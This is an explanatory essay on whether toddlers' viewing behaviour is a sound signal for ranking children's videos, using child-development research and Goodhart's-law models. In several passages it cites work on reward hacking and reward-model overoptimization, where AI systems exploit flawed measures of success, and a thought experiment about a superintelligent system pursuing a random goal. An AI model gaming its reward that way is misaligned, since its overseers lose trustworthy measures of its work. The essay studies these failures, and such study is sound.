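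Longer-term studies show a similar pattern. Two-year-olds who watched more educational children's programs, such as *Sesame Street*, knew more letters, numbers and colors at ages three and four than those who mainly watched programs for adults. Each daily hour of entertainment television before age three was associated with double the odds of attention problems at seven, but educational television was not linked to these problems. Woods and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that linked higher-quality content to stronger language skills. Parents who choose *Sesame Street* may also read more to their children, so these comparisons can't isolate the program's effect.

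In experiments, researchers deal with this problem by deciding who watches what. In a randomized trial, Christakis and colleagues (2013) had families replace violent programs with age-appropriate ones, and preschool boys then had fewer behavior problems such as aggression. In another experiment, four-year-olds did worse on tests of self-control and attention immediately after a fast-paced cartoon than after a slow, educational one. That result is harder to interpret because the cartoons differed in more than pace. Both experiments support the view that content can affect children, but neither included toddlers, and the second measured only the immediate effect.

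SMU's *Screen time shapes not just how many words toddlers learn* describes a study, led by the psychologist Sarah Kucker, of 388 caregivers. Toddlers who watched more video knew proportionally fewer words for body parts but more for people and furniture, even after adjustment for their total vocabulary. It isn't clear whether a child with this mix of words is worse off.

The Digital Wellness Lab points out that most of this research concerns television. The findings may not apply to YouTube, where children also encounter autoplay and a huge number of videos made by people with no training in child development.

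### When popular videos do some good

Some heavily watched programs appear to serve toddlers well. Woods and colleagues gave *Sesame Street* and *Ms Rachel*, both popular, some of their best scores. The makers of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, a PBS series, work with child development experts, write songs that repeat each story's lesson, and leave long pauses for children to respond. On the Brookings panel, Radesky described children singing one of the show's songs to cope when their parents go out.

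These examples show that a video can both engage toddlers and be good for them, so popular videos aren't always bad. They don't show that engagement is a reliable guide to a video's value, because a platform would also need to know how often poor videos hold toddlers' attention just as well. Radesky says flashy videos can keep children staring at a screen through shallow engagement that involves little thought.

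Pleasure and calm also count toward a child's welfare, so a silly song that makes a toddler laugh does her some good even if it teaches her nothing. Watch time may be fairly good evidence of pleasure and calm. A child who keeps watching probably isn't bored, although she could be frightened or stuck in front of the screen.

A study summarized by Michigan Medicine suggests that phones and tablets can soothe a preschooler in the short term but reduce her chances to practice coping with emotions. A video that stopped a tantrum every afternoon would have high engagement but might leave her less able to calm down without it.

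The benefit of a video also depends on what it replaces. Guellai and colleagues suggest that television may harm language partly because children interact less with adults while it is on. A toddler whose father would otherwise have read to her loses that interaction. But if he was too tired to read and would have snapped at her, half an hour of a mediocre cartoon might have been better for both of them.

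## What happens when a system optimizes a signal that barely tracks value?

Salience affects how long toddlers look at a video, so a platform that searches for high watch time will tend to find salient videos. When watch time is barely related to whether a video is good for a child, ranking by it can be worse for her than a random order. Whether it is worse depends on how strongly watch time reflects value and how strongly it reflects salience, as a small model shows.

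### Choosing the top video

Suppose each video has a value V, which is how much good it does the child, and a salience S. A third quantity, e, covers everything else that affects viewing, such as autoplay or a nap. All three are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The platform can't see any of them. It sees only a signal M, such as watch time:

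M = aV + bS + ce, where a² + b² + c² = 1

The condition on the coefficients puts M on the same scale as the other quantities. It also means that a is the correlation between the signal and value, and b is the correlation between the signal and salience.

The platform shows the child whichever of n videos has the highest signal. Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. The top video has an expected value of a × m(n) and an expected salience of b × m(n).

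Finally, suppose that salience is somewhat bad for the child, so that her welfare from a video is V − 0.5S. Then:

expected welfare from the top video = (a − 0.5b) × m(n)

An average video scores zero. The coefficients in this table are illustrative, not estimates from data.

| Signal | Top of 100 | Top of 10,000 | Top of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) | +0.88 | +1.35 | +1.70 |
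| Toddler (a = 0.05, b = 0.6) | −0.63 | −0.96 | −1.22 |
| Pure noise (a = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 videos, the toddler's top video is slightly better than average in value (0.19) but far above average in salience (2.31). Subtracting half the salience, about 1.16, from the value brings her welfare down to about −0.96, which is worse than about 80% of the videos the platform could have shown her. By chance, the top video is still better than average about one time in five.

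Ranking videos by a toddler's viewing behavior is harmful, even though that behavior has a slightly positive correlation with value (0.05). Someone who checked only the correlation might conclude that the signal was useless but safe, like pure noise, because ranking by noise is the same as picking at random.

The sign of the result depends only on a − 0.5b. The number of competing videos measures selection pressure, or how hard a system searches for high values of the proxy. It affects only the size of the result, which grows slowly as videos are added. Going from 100 videos to a million doesn't quite double the harm to the toddler, and even a choice between two videos lowers her expected welfare by 0.14.

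### What the model leaves out

The most questionable number is the 0.5, which sets how much salience harms a child. The toddler's result turns negative once a unit of salience does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a unit of value does good. But the evidence that salience harms toddlers is thin, and salience may sometimes help them follow a program. If salience does no harm, the top video of 10,000 scores +0.19, so the signal is nearly worthless but not harmful. The same signal may work well for a parent who only needs to keep the child occupied.

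To show that ranking by watch time hurts children, we therefore need evidence that whatever watch time does track is bad for them, as well as evidence that it fails to track value.

The model also assumes that value and salience are unrelated. If salient videos tended to be better, the toddler's result would improve, becoming positive at a correlation of about 0.43. In the toddlers' viewing histories that Woods and colleagues coded, the correlation between educational content and distracting decoration was only 0.09. Decoration is only part of salience and educational content only part of value, but this finding is no reason to expect a correlation near 0.43.

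The model's other omissions could affect its results in either direction. Unlike real recommenders, it doesn't personalize its choices, combine several signals or filter out some videos. It scores each video alone, so it leaves out how long the session lasts and what the child would otherwise have been doing. It also treats every extra minute of watching the same, whether it is the second or the two-hundredth.

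### A good proxy that decays and a weak one with little to lose

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed measures of success, describes how a proxy that works at first usually becomes less reliable. Early in training, outputs that score well are better. Later, training pushes the system toward unusual outputs, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

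*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a text generator with three possible answers. The generator gives two reasonable answers 49% of the time each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives a third answer, with a quality of 0.4, only 2% of the time, but a flawed measure of quality scores this one highest. In ordinary use, the average quality is 0.74, and the measure looks informative because it ranks the better of the two common answers above the other. Under strong enough optimization for this measure, the generator gives almost nothing but the third answer, and the average quality falls toward 0.4.

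El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated something closer to a video platform, with a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the recommender has already shown. They compared 100,000 versions of the recommender using a measure that captured the user's original taste correctly but underestimated this drift. The measure's correlation with the user's actual satisfaction was 0.8, yet the version it ranked first scored 986 for satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They call the simulation suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

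In both examples, a check before optimization would have shown that the proxy was good. The toddler's signal in the worked model would fail the same check if someone measured its relationship with welfare. The signal hardly correlates with value even before optimization, and its relationship with welfare is the same whether two videos compete or a million. Optimizing it causes harm by steadily selecting for something other than value.

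If a proxy starts out good but gets worse as a platform optimizes it, the platform can still benefit by stopping early. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this, Goldilocks' law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. For any amount of information about what the designer wants, however small, some proxy carrying that amount will improve on an uninformed choice if the system optimizes it gently enough. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, not that toddlers' viewing behavior is one. Optimizing for that behavior more gently reduces the harm but never produces a benefit.

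Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when further optimization will begin to backfire. With the toddler's signal, the harm starts with the first comparison, which should make the problem easier to detect. If raters could judge welfare accurately, comparing 100 videos that each ranked first out of 100 on this signal with 100 random videos would probably be enough to reveal it.

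Another recent result is more reassuring, but it doesn't cover the toddler case. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a goal and an error (the difference between the measure and the goal) that are both normally distributed and may be correlated. They prove that harder selection keeps improving the goal even as the correlation between goal and measure fades among the top candidates, which they call benign. Their formula for the improvement gives the same factor of a − 0.5b when applied to the worked model.

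The proof requires the goal to vary more than the error. A platform could meet this condition in the adult example just by rescaling the signal, for instance by halving every score. No rescaling works in the toddler example, because videos with higher scores tend to be less valuable.

Marklund and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a worthless signal is always harmless. They compare a robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal. The random robot falls over and lies there, while the superintelligent one might rearrange the world with disastrous results, even though its goal contains no more information about what people want than the random movements do. Pure noise is harmless in the worked model because the platform can only pick from existing videos, most of which are ordinary. A system that could also make videos or reshape a child's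 habits would have more ways to do damage. Their theorems concern systems far more capable than a video recommender, so the comparison is a reason for caution about the model and doesn't establish anything about YouTube.

### Which types of Goodhart failure fit?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once.

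Regressional Goodhart is the type built into the worked model. Anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The squares of the model's coefficients give the share of the winner's high score that comes from each source. For the toddler, about 64% comes from chance, 36% from salience and 0.25% from value.

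In the simplest version that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, though, the winner is still better than average, just by less than its score suggests. The toddler's result is worse because her signal has what they call an ignored additional cause, salience, which is bad for her under the model's assumptions.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest type to overcome, since Bayes' rule can correct an inflated score. For the toddler, the correction would shrink every video's estimated value to almost nothing but leave the videos in the same order. A platform that estimated welfare instead would have to reverse the ranking and show her the videos that toddlers watch least. Outside the model, this would be foolish, since many of those videos are probably incomprehensible to her.

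In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. The worked model excludes this possibility because it uses the same relationship at every value. With real watch time, the relationship may well change. Up to a point, more minutes might mean a child is following the story, but the highest totals could come from videos that keep playing after she has fallen asleep. How often this happens with toddlers is unknown.

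Causal Goodhart happens when someone's intervention changes the relationship between a measure and the value it is meant to track. One kind is metric manipulation, such as a teacher raising test scores by altering the grades. The Coco experiment showed that autoplay has a similar effect on watch time, whatever the platform's reason for offering it. Autoplay distorts the ranking of videos because it adds more minutes to some, such as those that often come next in the queue, than to others. If it added the same number of minutes to every video, the ranking would not change.

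*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes another causal problem. Long answers from a chatbot may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but a system that selects for length can get longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a platform that rewarded video length because longer videos tend to be more educational might get longer videos that are no more educational.

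Adversarial Goodhart involves people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. People who earn advertising money from views have good reason to influence a video ranking, and the videos of the Elsagate period suggest that some of them did. The toddler isn't an adversary, because she isn't trying to influence the ranking.

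*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an early version of these categories, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition partly supports the second objection, because it requires optimization to make a statistical relationship collapse. By that definition, ranking videos by a toddler's watch time is mostly just using a bad measure, though Goodhart's law would still apply to the changes that autoplay and uploaders cause.

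### When a few videos have enormous scores

The worked model uses normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. They are more common in heavy-tailed distributions, where a very large total usually comes from one enormous component. This can completely change the effect of strong selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider selecting items by a proxy that equals true value plus an independent error. If the error has very light tails, as a normal distribution does, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected items rises without limit as the minimum score rises. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the tail of the value, their expected value eventually falls back to what it would be without selection. They call this second result catastrophic Goodhart.

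El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that selection can help at first and then undo the gains as it gets stricter. They suggest that when true quality has a limited range and errors are heavy-tailed, a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with true quality may become counterproductive for selecting anything less than the top 49%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

In the worked model, the effect depends on which component has the heavy tail. Suppose it is e, because a few videos accumulate huge totals by running all night. With enough videos competing, the top-ranked video will be the one with the largest e, and its value and salience will be about average, so the ranking neither helps the adult nor harms the toddler.

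If salience has the heavy tail, a few videos hold children's attention far more strongly than the rest. As the pool grows, the winning video becomes more and more salient, but its value falls back to average. Expected welfare drops without limit for both the toddler and the adult, so adding videos can turn the adult's gain into a loss, rather than only change its size.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that maximizing a measure can do unlimited harm if its extreme errors are most common among the worst options, even when the errors average zero at every level of quality.

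We don't know which version is closest to toddlers' viewing. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and found them mostly consistent with light tails, but we can't draw conclusions about watch time from that result. They also warn that the error and the true value are probably not independent in practice, though some of their proofs assume they are.

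They point out that limiting the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. For example, a platform could cap how much one session counts, so that a video left on overnight couldn't dominate the ranking. A cap wouldn't help the toddler in the original example, because the harm there doesn't depend on extreme scores.

### When videomakers copy the winners

The pool of videos also changes, because people keep making more and can see which ones did well. In 2017, The Atlantic described how makers imitate popular videos because children watch the same kinds over and over. Children click on the imitations, YouTube's algorithm recommends them more widely, and makers produce more. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the same tendency among creators in general, who move toward formats and topics known to draw engagement. Neither source measures how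 strong the effect is for toddlers' videos.

The worked model can show why copying matters. Suppose that makers look at the top video out of every hundred, and that the average of the next batch moves halfway from the old average toward that winner. The variety within each batch stays the same. For the toddler's signal, each round changes the average welfare of the pool by:

0.5 × (−0.25) × 2.51 ≈ −0.31

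After three rounds, the average video scores about −0.94. In the original pool, it took a search through 10,000 videos to find one expected to be that bad. A parent who ignored the rankings and picked a video at random would now do about as badly. When the same process uses the adult's signal, the average rises by 0.44 each round, so copying isn't bad in itself.

But makers probably find salience easier to copy than value, because the bright colors and familiar characters in a popular video are more obvious than the work that makes a program suit a two-year-old's understanding. If makers reproduced salience more than about 3.3 times as faithfully as value, even the adult's pool would get worse with each round. The adult's top video would still be better than the others in its batch, so a platform that compared only current videos might not notice the decline.

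Optimizing a worthless signal can also lower the quality of what creators make. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model of how creators respond to recommendations. In one version, the algorithm matches viewers with their favorite category but ignores quality, so creators gain nothing from effort and quality collapses. A platform that gave toddlers nursery rhymes but ranked them by a signal unrelated to quality would create a similar incentive. Quality partly recovers in the model if the algorithm recommends only videos above a minimum standard, because capable creators do just enough to meet it. This only works if the standard measures quality, whereas a minimum watch time for toddlers' videos would reward whatever keeps them watching.

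Viewers can also push creators to improve quality by refusing to watch. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement through quality, which takes a lot of effort, or through tricks such as clickbait, which take little effort but are unpleasant for the viewer. Viewers turn down anything that would leave them worse off than not watching. A creator who uses more tricks must therefore add enough quality to make the video worth watching, so the best content in the model tends to contain the most tricks. Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in Twitter data.

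Even with such discerning viewers, ranking by engagement can leave people worse off than random recommendations from the videos they would accept. Toddlers are much less able to refuse a video. Immorlica and colleagues don't analyze viewers who accept everything, but in their model such viewers would give creators no reason to work on quality, since tricks raise engagement with less effort. A toddler can wander off when she is bored, which puts some limit on how dull a video can be. She is less likely to leave because a video is bad for her, so a parent has to refuse it for her, and the parent may be in another room.

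## Can better inference or other measures make up for the missing judgement?

Adults also watch videos they later wish they had skipped. A woman who meant to watch one clip before bed and is still scrolling at one in the morning leaves a misleading viewing record, but nobody concludes that her data are worthless. A defender of engagement signals could therefore argue that toddlers differ from adults only in degree, and that platforms can use the same remedies for both.

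*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the adult problem mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host with a bowl of chips. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or she may be hoping the host will move it. If the host refills the bowl because it is empty, he may make things worse for her.

In the model, an impulsive part of the viewer reacts to each video immediately. If the video appeals to that part, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, a more thoughtful part decides whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful part's preferences as the viewer's real ones. Her session then depends on four quantities:

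- v is the average value of a video to her while she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive part, which they call moreishness.

expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the videos she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she would rather have stopped. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Here are two invented feeds, with v = 4 and W = 1:

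| | q | p | Videos she wanted | Videos she didn't | Total | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Moreish feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The two feeds have the same average session length and the same distribution of session lengths, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. Even with a million sessions from each feed, a platform couldn't tell from their length which feed served people better.

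Suppose the platform now makes the second feed more moreish. Her average session grows from six videos to eight, while her benefit falls from two to zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the viewer with no benefit.

They conclude that engagement can sometimes be a good guide. If no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximizing engagement gives viewers nearly the best result available. Moreish videos can also be more enjoyable, in which case some moreishness helps.

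### Asking the viewer afterwards

A platform can find out which kind of feed it has by asking viewers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying them after sessions and checking whether satisfaction rises with session length. Satisfaction would keep rising on the satisfying feed but eventually fall on the moreish one. The platform could also ask viewers how long they had wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. It could use even a modest number of answers to interpret a huge number of sessions.

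The comparison with toddlers fails here because an adult can say the next day that she regrets watching. A two-year-old can't judge how she spent the afternoon, and by the time she is old enough to try, she won't remember the videos. The behavior of adults and toddlers may well differ only in degree, since a tired adult at one in the morning may choose no better than a small child.

The model also depends on viewers quitting to limit the damage. With a toddler, the parent usually decides whether to open the app again, so return visits may be better evidence than minutes watched. But those visits are evidence about the parent, who may benefit from the part of the session that the model counts as a loss. If a more moreish feed gives a father another twenty minutes to cook, he may open the app more often.

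Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't require asking viewers anything. When a platform introduces autoplay, it can check which videos gain the most viewing. If celebrity gossip gains far more than science, gossip is probably more moreish. YouTube could run the same comparison on nursery rhymes and toy videos. However, a toddler's video might also gain because it often plays with no one in the room. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions can't come from data alone and depend on the designer's intuition about what a feature does.

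### Why more data won't settle it

A platform might instead hope to work out what toddlers want from much more behavior, such as every tap, pause and swipe by millions of children. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behavior alone can't be enough. They divide the explanation of anyone's behavior into what the person wants and how the person gets from wanting to acting, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. When a toddler taps a surprise-egg video, for example, both of these explanations fit:

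- She likes the egg video, and she taps what she likes.
- She has no preference, and she taps the biggest picture.

A platform could test the second explanation by making the egg picture smaller. If she still taps it, size wasn't the reason. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer already knew what a person would do in every situation, any set of wants would still fit that behavior. No such experiment could rule out, for example, that she hates the egg video and always taps what she hates.

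A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest one doesn't help. Changing "likes" to "hates" in both halves of a sensible explanation barely lengthens the program. An explanation in which the person wants to do whatever she does is also very short. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. They argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and the results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

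People routinely work out what others want because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and conclude that observed behavior alone can't supply them. Kleinberg and colleagues make one when they treat the thoughtful part of a person as the real person.

Despite the theorem, we can still learn something about a toddler's tastes. A girl who finds the train video wherever it appears on the screen almost certainly likes trains. But the assumption that people usually pick what they want, which is a reasonable starting point for adults, is in doubt for a two-year-old facing a screen of thumbnails.

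### Signals with a known meaning

One way to add an assumption is for a platform to calibrate the meaning of common signals using an anchor signal, which is rarer but has a fairly clear meaning. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt developed this approach with Twitter data in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021). Their anchor was the "See less often" button. Someone who presses it almost certainly didn't value the post, although many people who dislike a post don't press it.

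A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose people press the button only on posts they don't value, and on a fixed share s of those, whatever else they do. Then for any behavior, such as reading a post for a long time:

share of posts with a press = s × share of posts they didn't value

Suppose s is 2%, meaning that people press the button on 2% of the posts they didn't value. If they press it on 0.4% of the posts they read for a long time and 1.2% of those they leave immediately, they didn't value 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. Even without knowing s, the platform could tell that unwanted posts are three times as common in the second group.

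Suppose a toddler hits the button by accident on 1% of videos, whether she likes them or not. The rate will be the same for videos she watches to the end and those she leaves after five seconds. The calculation would then suggest that she didn't value half the videos in each group, and that leaving early means nothing. Restlessness could also look like dislike, because a restless child who taps constantly will both leave more videos and hit the button more often.

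Toddlers also react to videos by crying, turning away or asking for the same song at breakfast. A parent may notice these signs, but a platform doesn't record them, and a toddler may cry because a video frightened her or because it ended. If she repeatedly finds the same video in different places on the screen, that could provide a check on inferences about what she likes. Checking inferences about her welfare requires someone else's judgement, because she has no opinion about her vocabulary or her sleep.

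### Setting aside uninformed choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a different remedy in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They judge what makes people better off by their choices, but exclude choices people made without properly understanding their situation. They give the example of Americans visiting Britain who look left, step into the street and get hit by traffic from the right, since nobody would conclude that they wanted to be hit. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

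In the invented session with the counting song, this rule would remove the nine videos that autoplay started, along with the "like" that the child's palm triggered. It would keep the one meaningful view, which is the song the father chose.

Better inference would first have to identify who tapped, which the log doesn't record. It would also need evidence from outside the log that a choice was uninformed, such as the finding that two-year-olds tap a screen even when an app has told them to wait. Deciding what counts as uninformed requires a normative assumption.

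The harder problem is that Bernheim and Rangel's method draws its conclusions from the choices left after suspect ones are excluded, and a toddler would have almost none left. An adult would lose some late-night scrolling but keep thousands of ordinary choices. We could infer almost nothing about the toddler this way, so an adult would have to judge on her behalf.

### Borrowing an adult's judgement

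Parents are the obvious people to ask, since they know the child and have the authority to decide. But they can approve only videos they have come across, and they can misjudge how much a video teaches. If their approval determined the ranking, videomakers would also have good reason to appeal to parents, for example by putting "learning" in a title, which is much easier than making a video that teaches.

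Adding adults' ratings of the same material may not help a platform that has too little data on children. *Can we leverage rating patterns from traditional users to enhance recommendations* (Madrazo Azpiazu, Green and colleagues, 2018) tested this with films. It combined about 28,000 ratings from a site where children review movies with a million from a general film site, then predicted the children's ratings with three standard methods. Adding the general site's ratings made all three less accurate. The typical error rose from 0.82 to 0.88 stars with the best method and from 0.86 to 1.31 with the most affected one. Using only adults who had rated at least two children's movies helped slightly.

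The children mostly gave four or five stars, whereas the adults used the whole scale. This partly explains the result, because ratings that barely vary are easy to predict, but it also means the children's ratings did little to distinguish one film from another. The children were old enough to review movies, so they were well past toddlerhood, and the adults were rating films for themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence against substituting adults' tastes for children's, but weaker evidence about parents judging on a child's behalf.

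Experts could provide the judgement of quality that toddlers can't. If trained raters scored 400 randomly chosen videos, a platform could estimate the correlation between their scores and toddlers' watch time to within about 0.1. But if the correlation proved weak, calibrating watch time against the scores wouldn't make it a good measure of quality.

To rank videos by quality, the platform would need scores for the videos themselves. One rater spending ten minutes per video, six hours a day, would need nearly 28,000 working days to score a million. Software trained on the experts' scores could cover the rest, but its predictions would be a new proxy. Videomakers could learn to raise their predicted scores, perhaps by adding a question and a pause to an egg video. Experts' scores also depend on their values. For example, Woods and colleagues deducted a point for vicarious pleasure.

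Comprehension tests depend less on anyone's opinion. A two-year-old can't answer many questions about a plot, but researchers could compare how long she looks at intact and scrambled versions, as in the *Teletubbies* experiment. The test would need dozens of children per video, so it suits a producer with a few episodes better than a platform with millions of uploads. A toddler can also follow a video without getting anything from it.

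### Two distractor tests

*Sesame Street* combined several of these measures. *The Great Distractor* (Bridle, 2021) reports that the psychologist Edward Palmer tested episodes by placing a slide projector next to the television. The projector showed a new picture every seven and a half seconds, such as a rainbow, a leaf on rippling water or an Escher drawing. Every six and a half seconds, observers noted what was holding the children's attention. The producers changed or dropped material that lost to the slides, a process Palmer compared to survival of the fittest. By the time episodes were broadcast, attention ratings averaged around 85 to 90%.

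In 2022, The New York Times described a similar test at Moonbug, the company that makes *CoComelon*. A child watches an episode on one screen while a smaller screen nearby, which the company calls the Distractatron, shows dull everyday scenes, such as someone pouring coffee or getting a haircut. Staff note when the child looks away from the show.

The two tests measure almost the same thing. Both are better than watch time, because the child has something else to look at and an adult checks where she is looking. A toddler in a high chair with a tablet may have nothing else to look at and no adult checking. But neither test measures whether the child gains anything by looking.

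At *Sesame Street*, other work addressed that question. Before the producers tested anything for attention, child development experts had worked out a curriculum in day-long seminars. The show's makers also paid for extensive research into its effects. The producers therefore mostly used the distractor to choose among segments written to teach a particular thing. A segment had to hold attention to be useful, but that alone didn't justify it.

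The Times's account of the Distractatron describes research on attention. Moonbug may also do other research, and whether it does matters more than its use of a second screen, because a producer who tests only what keeps children looking will tend to select for salience, as in the worked model.

Bridle describes YouTube as Palmer's distractor on an enormous scale, with no aim for the attention beyond profit. That is too harsh on YouTube's motives, since the company also surveys viewers and removes some harmful videos. The comparison also makes YouTube's measurement sound better than it is, because YouTube can't see where children are looking the way Palmer's observers could.

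### Letting the menu do the judging

Adults can also judge in advance, by deciding what a child may choose from. In the 1920s and 1930s, the American pediatrician Clara Davis let 15 newly weaned infants choose all their food, some of them for several years. At each meal, a nurse set out dishes of simple, unprocessed foods, including milk, fruit, vegetables, grains, meat and fish. She gave the child only what the child reached for or pointed to, and wasn't allowed to encourage any choice.

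The children ate strange meals and developed sudden enthusiasms, but they grew well and were healthy. Davis pointed out that little on the table could make a bad diet, though people have often cited the result as evidence that small children choose best for themselves. She thought adults should keep deciding which foods to offer. She hoped to repeat the experiment with processed foods but never got the money.

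Davis's study had no comparison group, and the children lived in an institution, so it is weak evidence about appetite. It is more useful as an illustration of how good options can make up for poor judgement, because an infant who chose at random from the dishes might also have eaten fairly well.

Food is an imperfect comparison for video because hunger fades as a child eats, while attentional inertia can keep her watching. Even with a good catalog, someone would still need to decide when she should stop.

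Smile and Learn, an educational technology company, runs a closed library of about a hundred games, stories and videos for children aged 2 to 10. In *Data-Driven Interaction Review of an Ed-Tech Application*, Baldominos and Quintana (2019) tested three ways of filling the first three places in the library's row of recommendations. They randomly assigned each child to get the most popular games, games that similar children had played, or a random selection. Baldominos was affiliated with the company.

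| Recommendations | Average time per child on recommended games | Average number of plays |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 20.0 minutes | 6.7 |
| Played by similar children | 12.9 minutes | 4.2 |
| Random | 12.3 minutes | 4.8 |

These averages include only children who played something from the recommendations. They clearly played popular games for longer. Recommendations based on each child's own history did no better than chance, although a better algorithm might have made better use of that history. The company had decided not to rely on children's ratings because small children may be unable to score a game sensibly.

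The recommender's picks filled the first three of the seven places, and random games filled the other four. The first three received 57% of the clicks. This looks like an effect of position, as may have happened in the Coco app, but the experiment can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the recommender's choices.

For a parent, the filter may be the most important part of the design. In all three groups, the software removed games that weren't good enough or were meant for other ages, so even the random recommendations were games that staff had judged suitable. But the study still measured success among these games by plays and minutes, so the results don't show which games did children any good.

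The worked model from the previous section suggests how much a catalog could help. Suppose adults choose 20 videos whose average welfare score is one point above that of the open platform, with the same spread. If these are ranked by the toddler's signal, the top video has an expected score of about +0.53, compared with −0.96 for the top of 10,000 unfiltered videos. A random pick from the catalog would average +1, so the ranking still lowers the expected score, but by less than the catalog raises it.

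Catalogs have their own weaknesses. Whoever chooses the contents may choose badly or favor a business partner. A small catalog leaves out good videos that nobody has reviewed, and a child who gets bored with it may go back to YouTube on a parent's phone.

### Turning off autoplay

Limits on autoplay would remove many of the views that nobody chose, so parents' choices would make up a larger share of the log. But the limits wouldn't help a platform tell a good video from a bad one, and video makers can easily get around them. A two-hour compilation of nursery rhymes plays for as long as twenty separate videos without autoplay.

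In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a suggested break works by giving the thoughtful part of the viewer a chance to leave. That part of a toddler may not be well developed. A break works for her if an adult hears the music stop and comes back, or if she gets bored and wanders off, but she might also tap the screen until something starts.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms comply with the law. It recommends that platforms turn autoplay off by default for minors. It also recommends that they prioritize explicit signals from young users, such as selected topics or survey answers, over implicit ones such as viewing time and clicks.

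In its guidelines, the Commission treats implicit signals as ambiguous evidence of what a young person wants, which is close to the claim under test. Its recommendation to favor explicit signals makes good sense for a 14-year-old, who can select topics, report a video and understand what will happen when she does. For a two-year-old, it could backfire if a platform took it literally, because a like she pressed accidentally with her palm would count for more than the hour of viewing around it. Explicit signals would need to come from her parent. A default for minors also won't help if she is using her father's account.

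### Measuring results for more than one person

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a recommender system's results separately for each group it affects, not just for the people who receive recommendations. It uses "consumers" for those who receive recommendations and "downstream stakeholders" for those affected by consumers' choices. If a system suggests books to a teacher, the teacher is the consumer, and the pupils and their parents are downstream stakeholders.

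These categories fit a toddler's viewing better than "the user" does, but the roles can change during a session. When the father picks the counting song, he is the consumer and his daughter is downstream, like the pupils. Once he leaves and autoplay chooses the videos, she receives the recommendations directly. The platform records both parts of the session under one account.

Burke and colleagues illustrate their method by listing goals and measures for everyone involved in a music service. A similar list for the father's tablet might look like this:

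| Who | What they want | Possible measure | Does the platform have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Time to cook, then an easy end | Session length compared with what he planned | Only if it asks him |
| Daughter | Something she can follow that doesn't upset her or cost her sleep | Comprehension tests, a parent's diary | No |
| Videomaker | An audience and income | Views, advertising revenue | Yes |
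| YouTube | Revenue and loyal customers | Watch time, return visits | Yes |

The platform has good measures for the two businesses but almost none for the family. Burke and colleagues note a similar gap in research, where the usual datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except the consumer.

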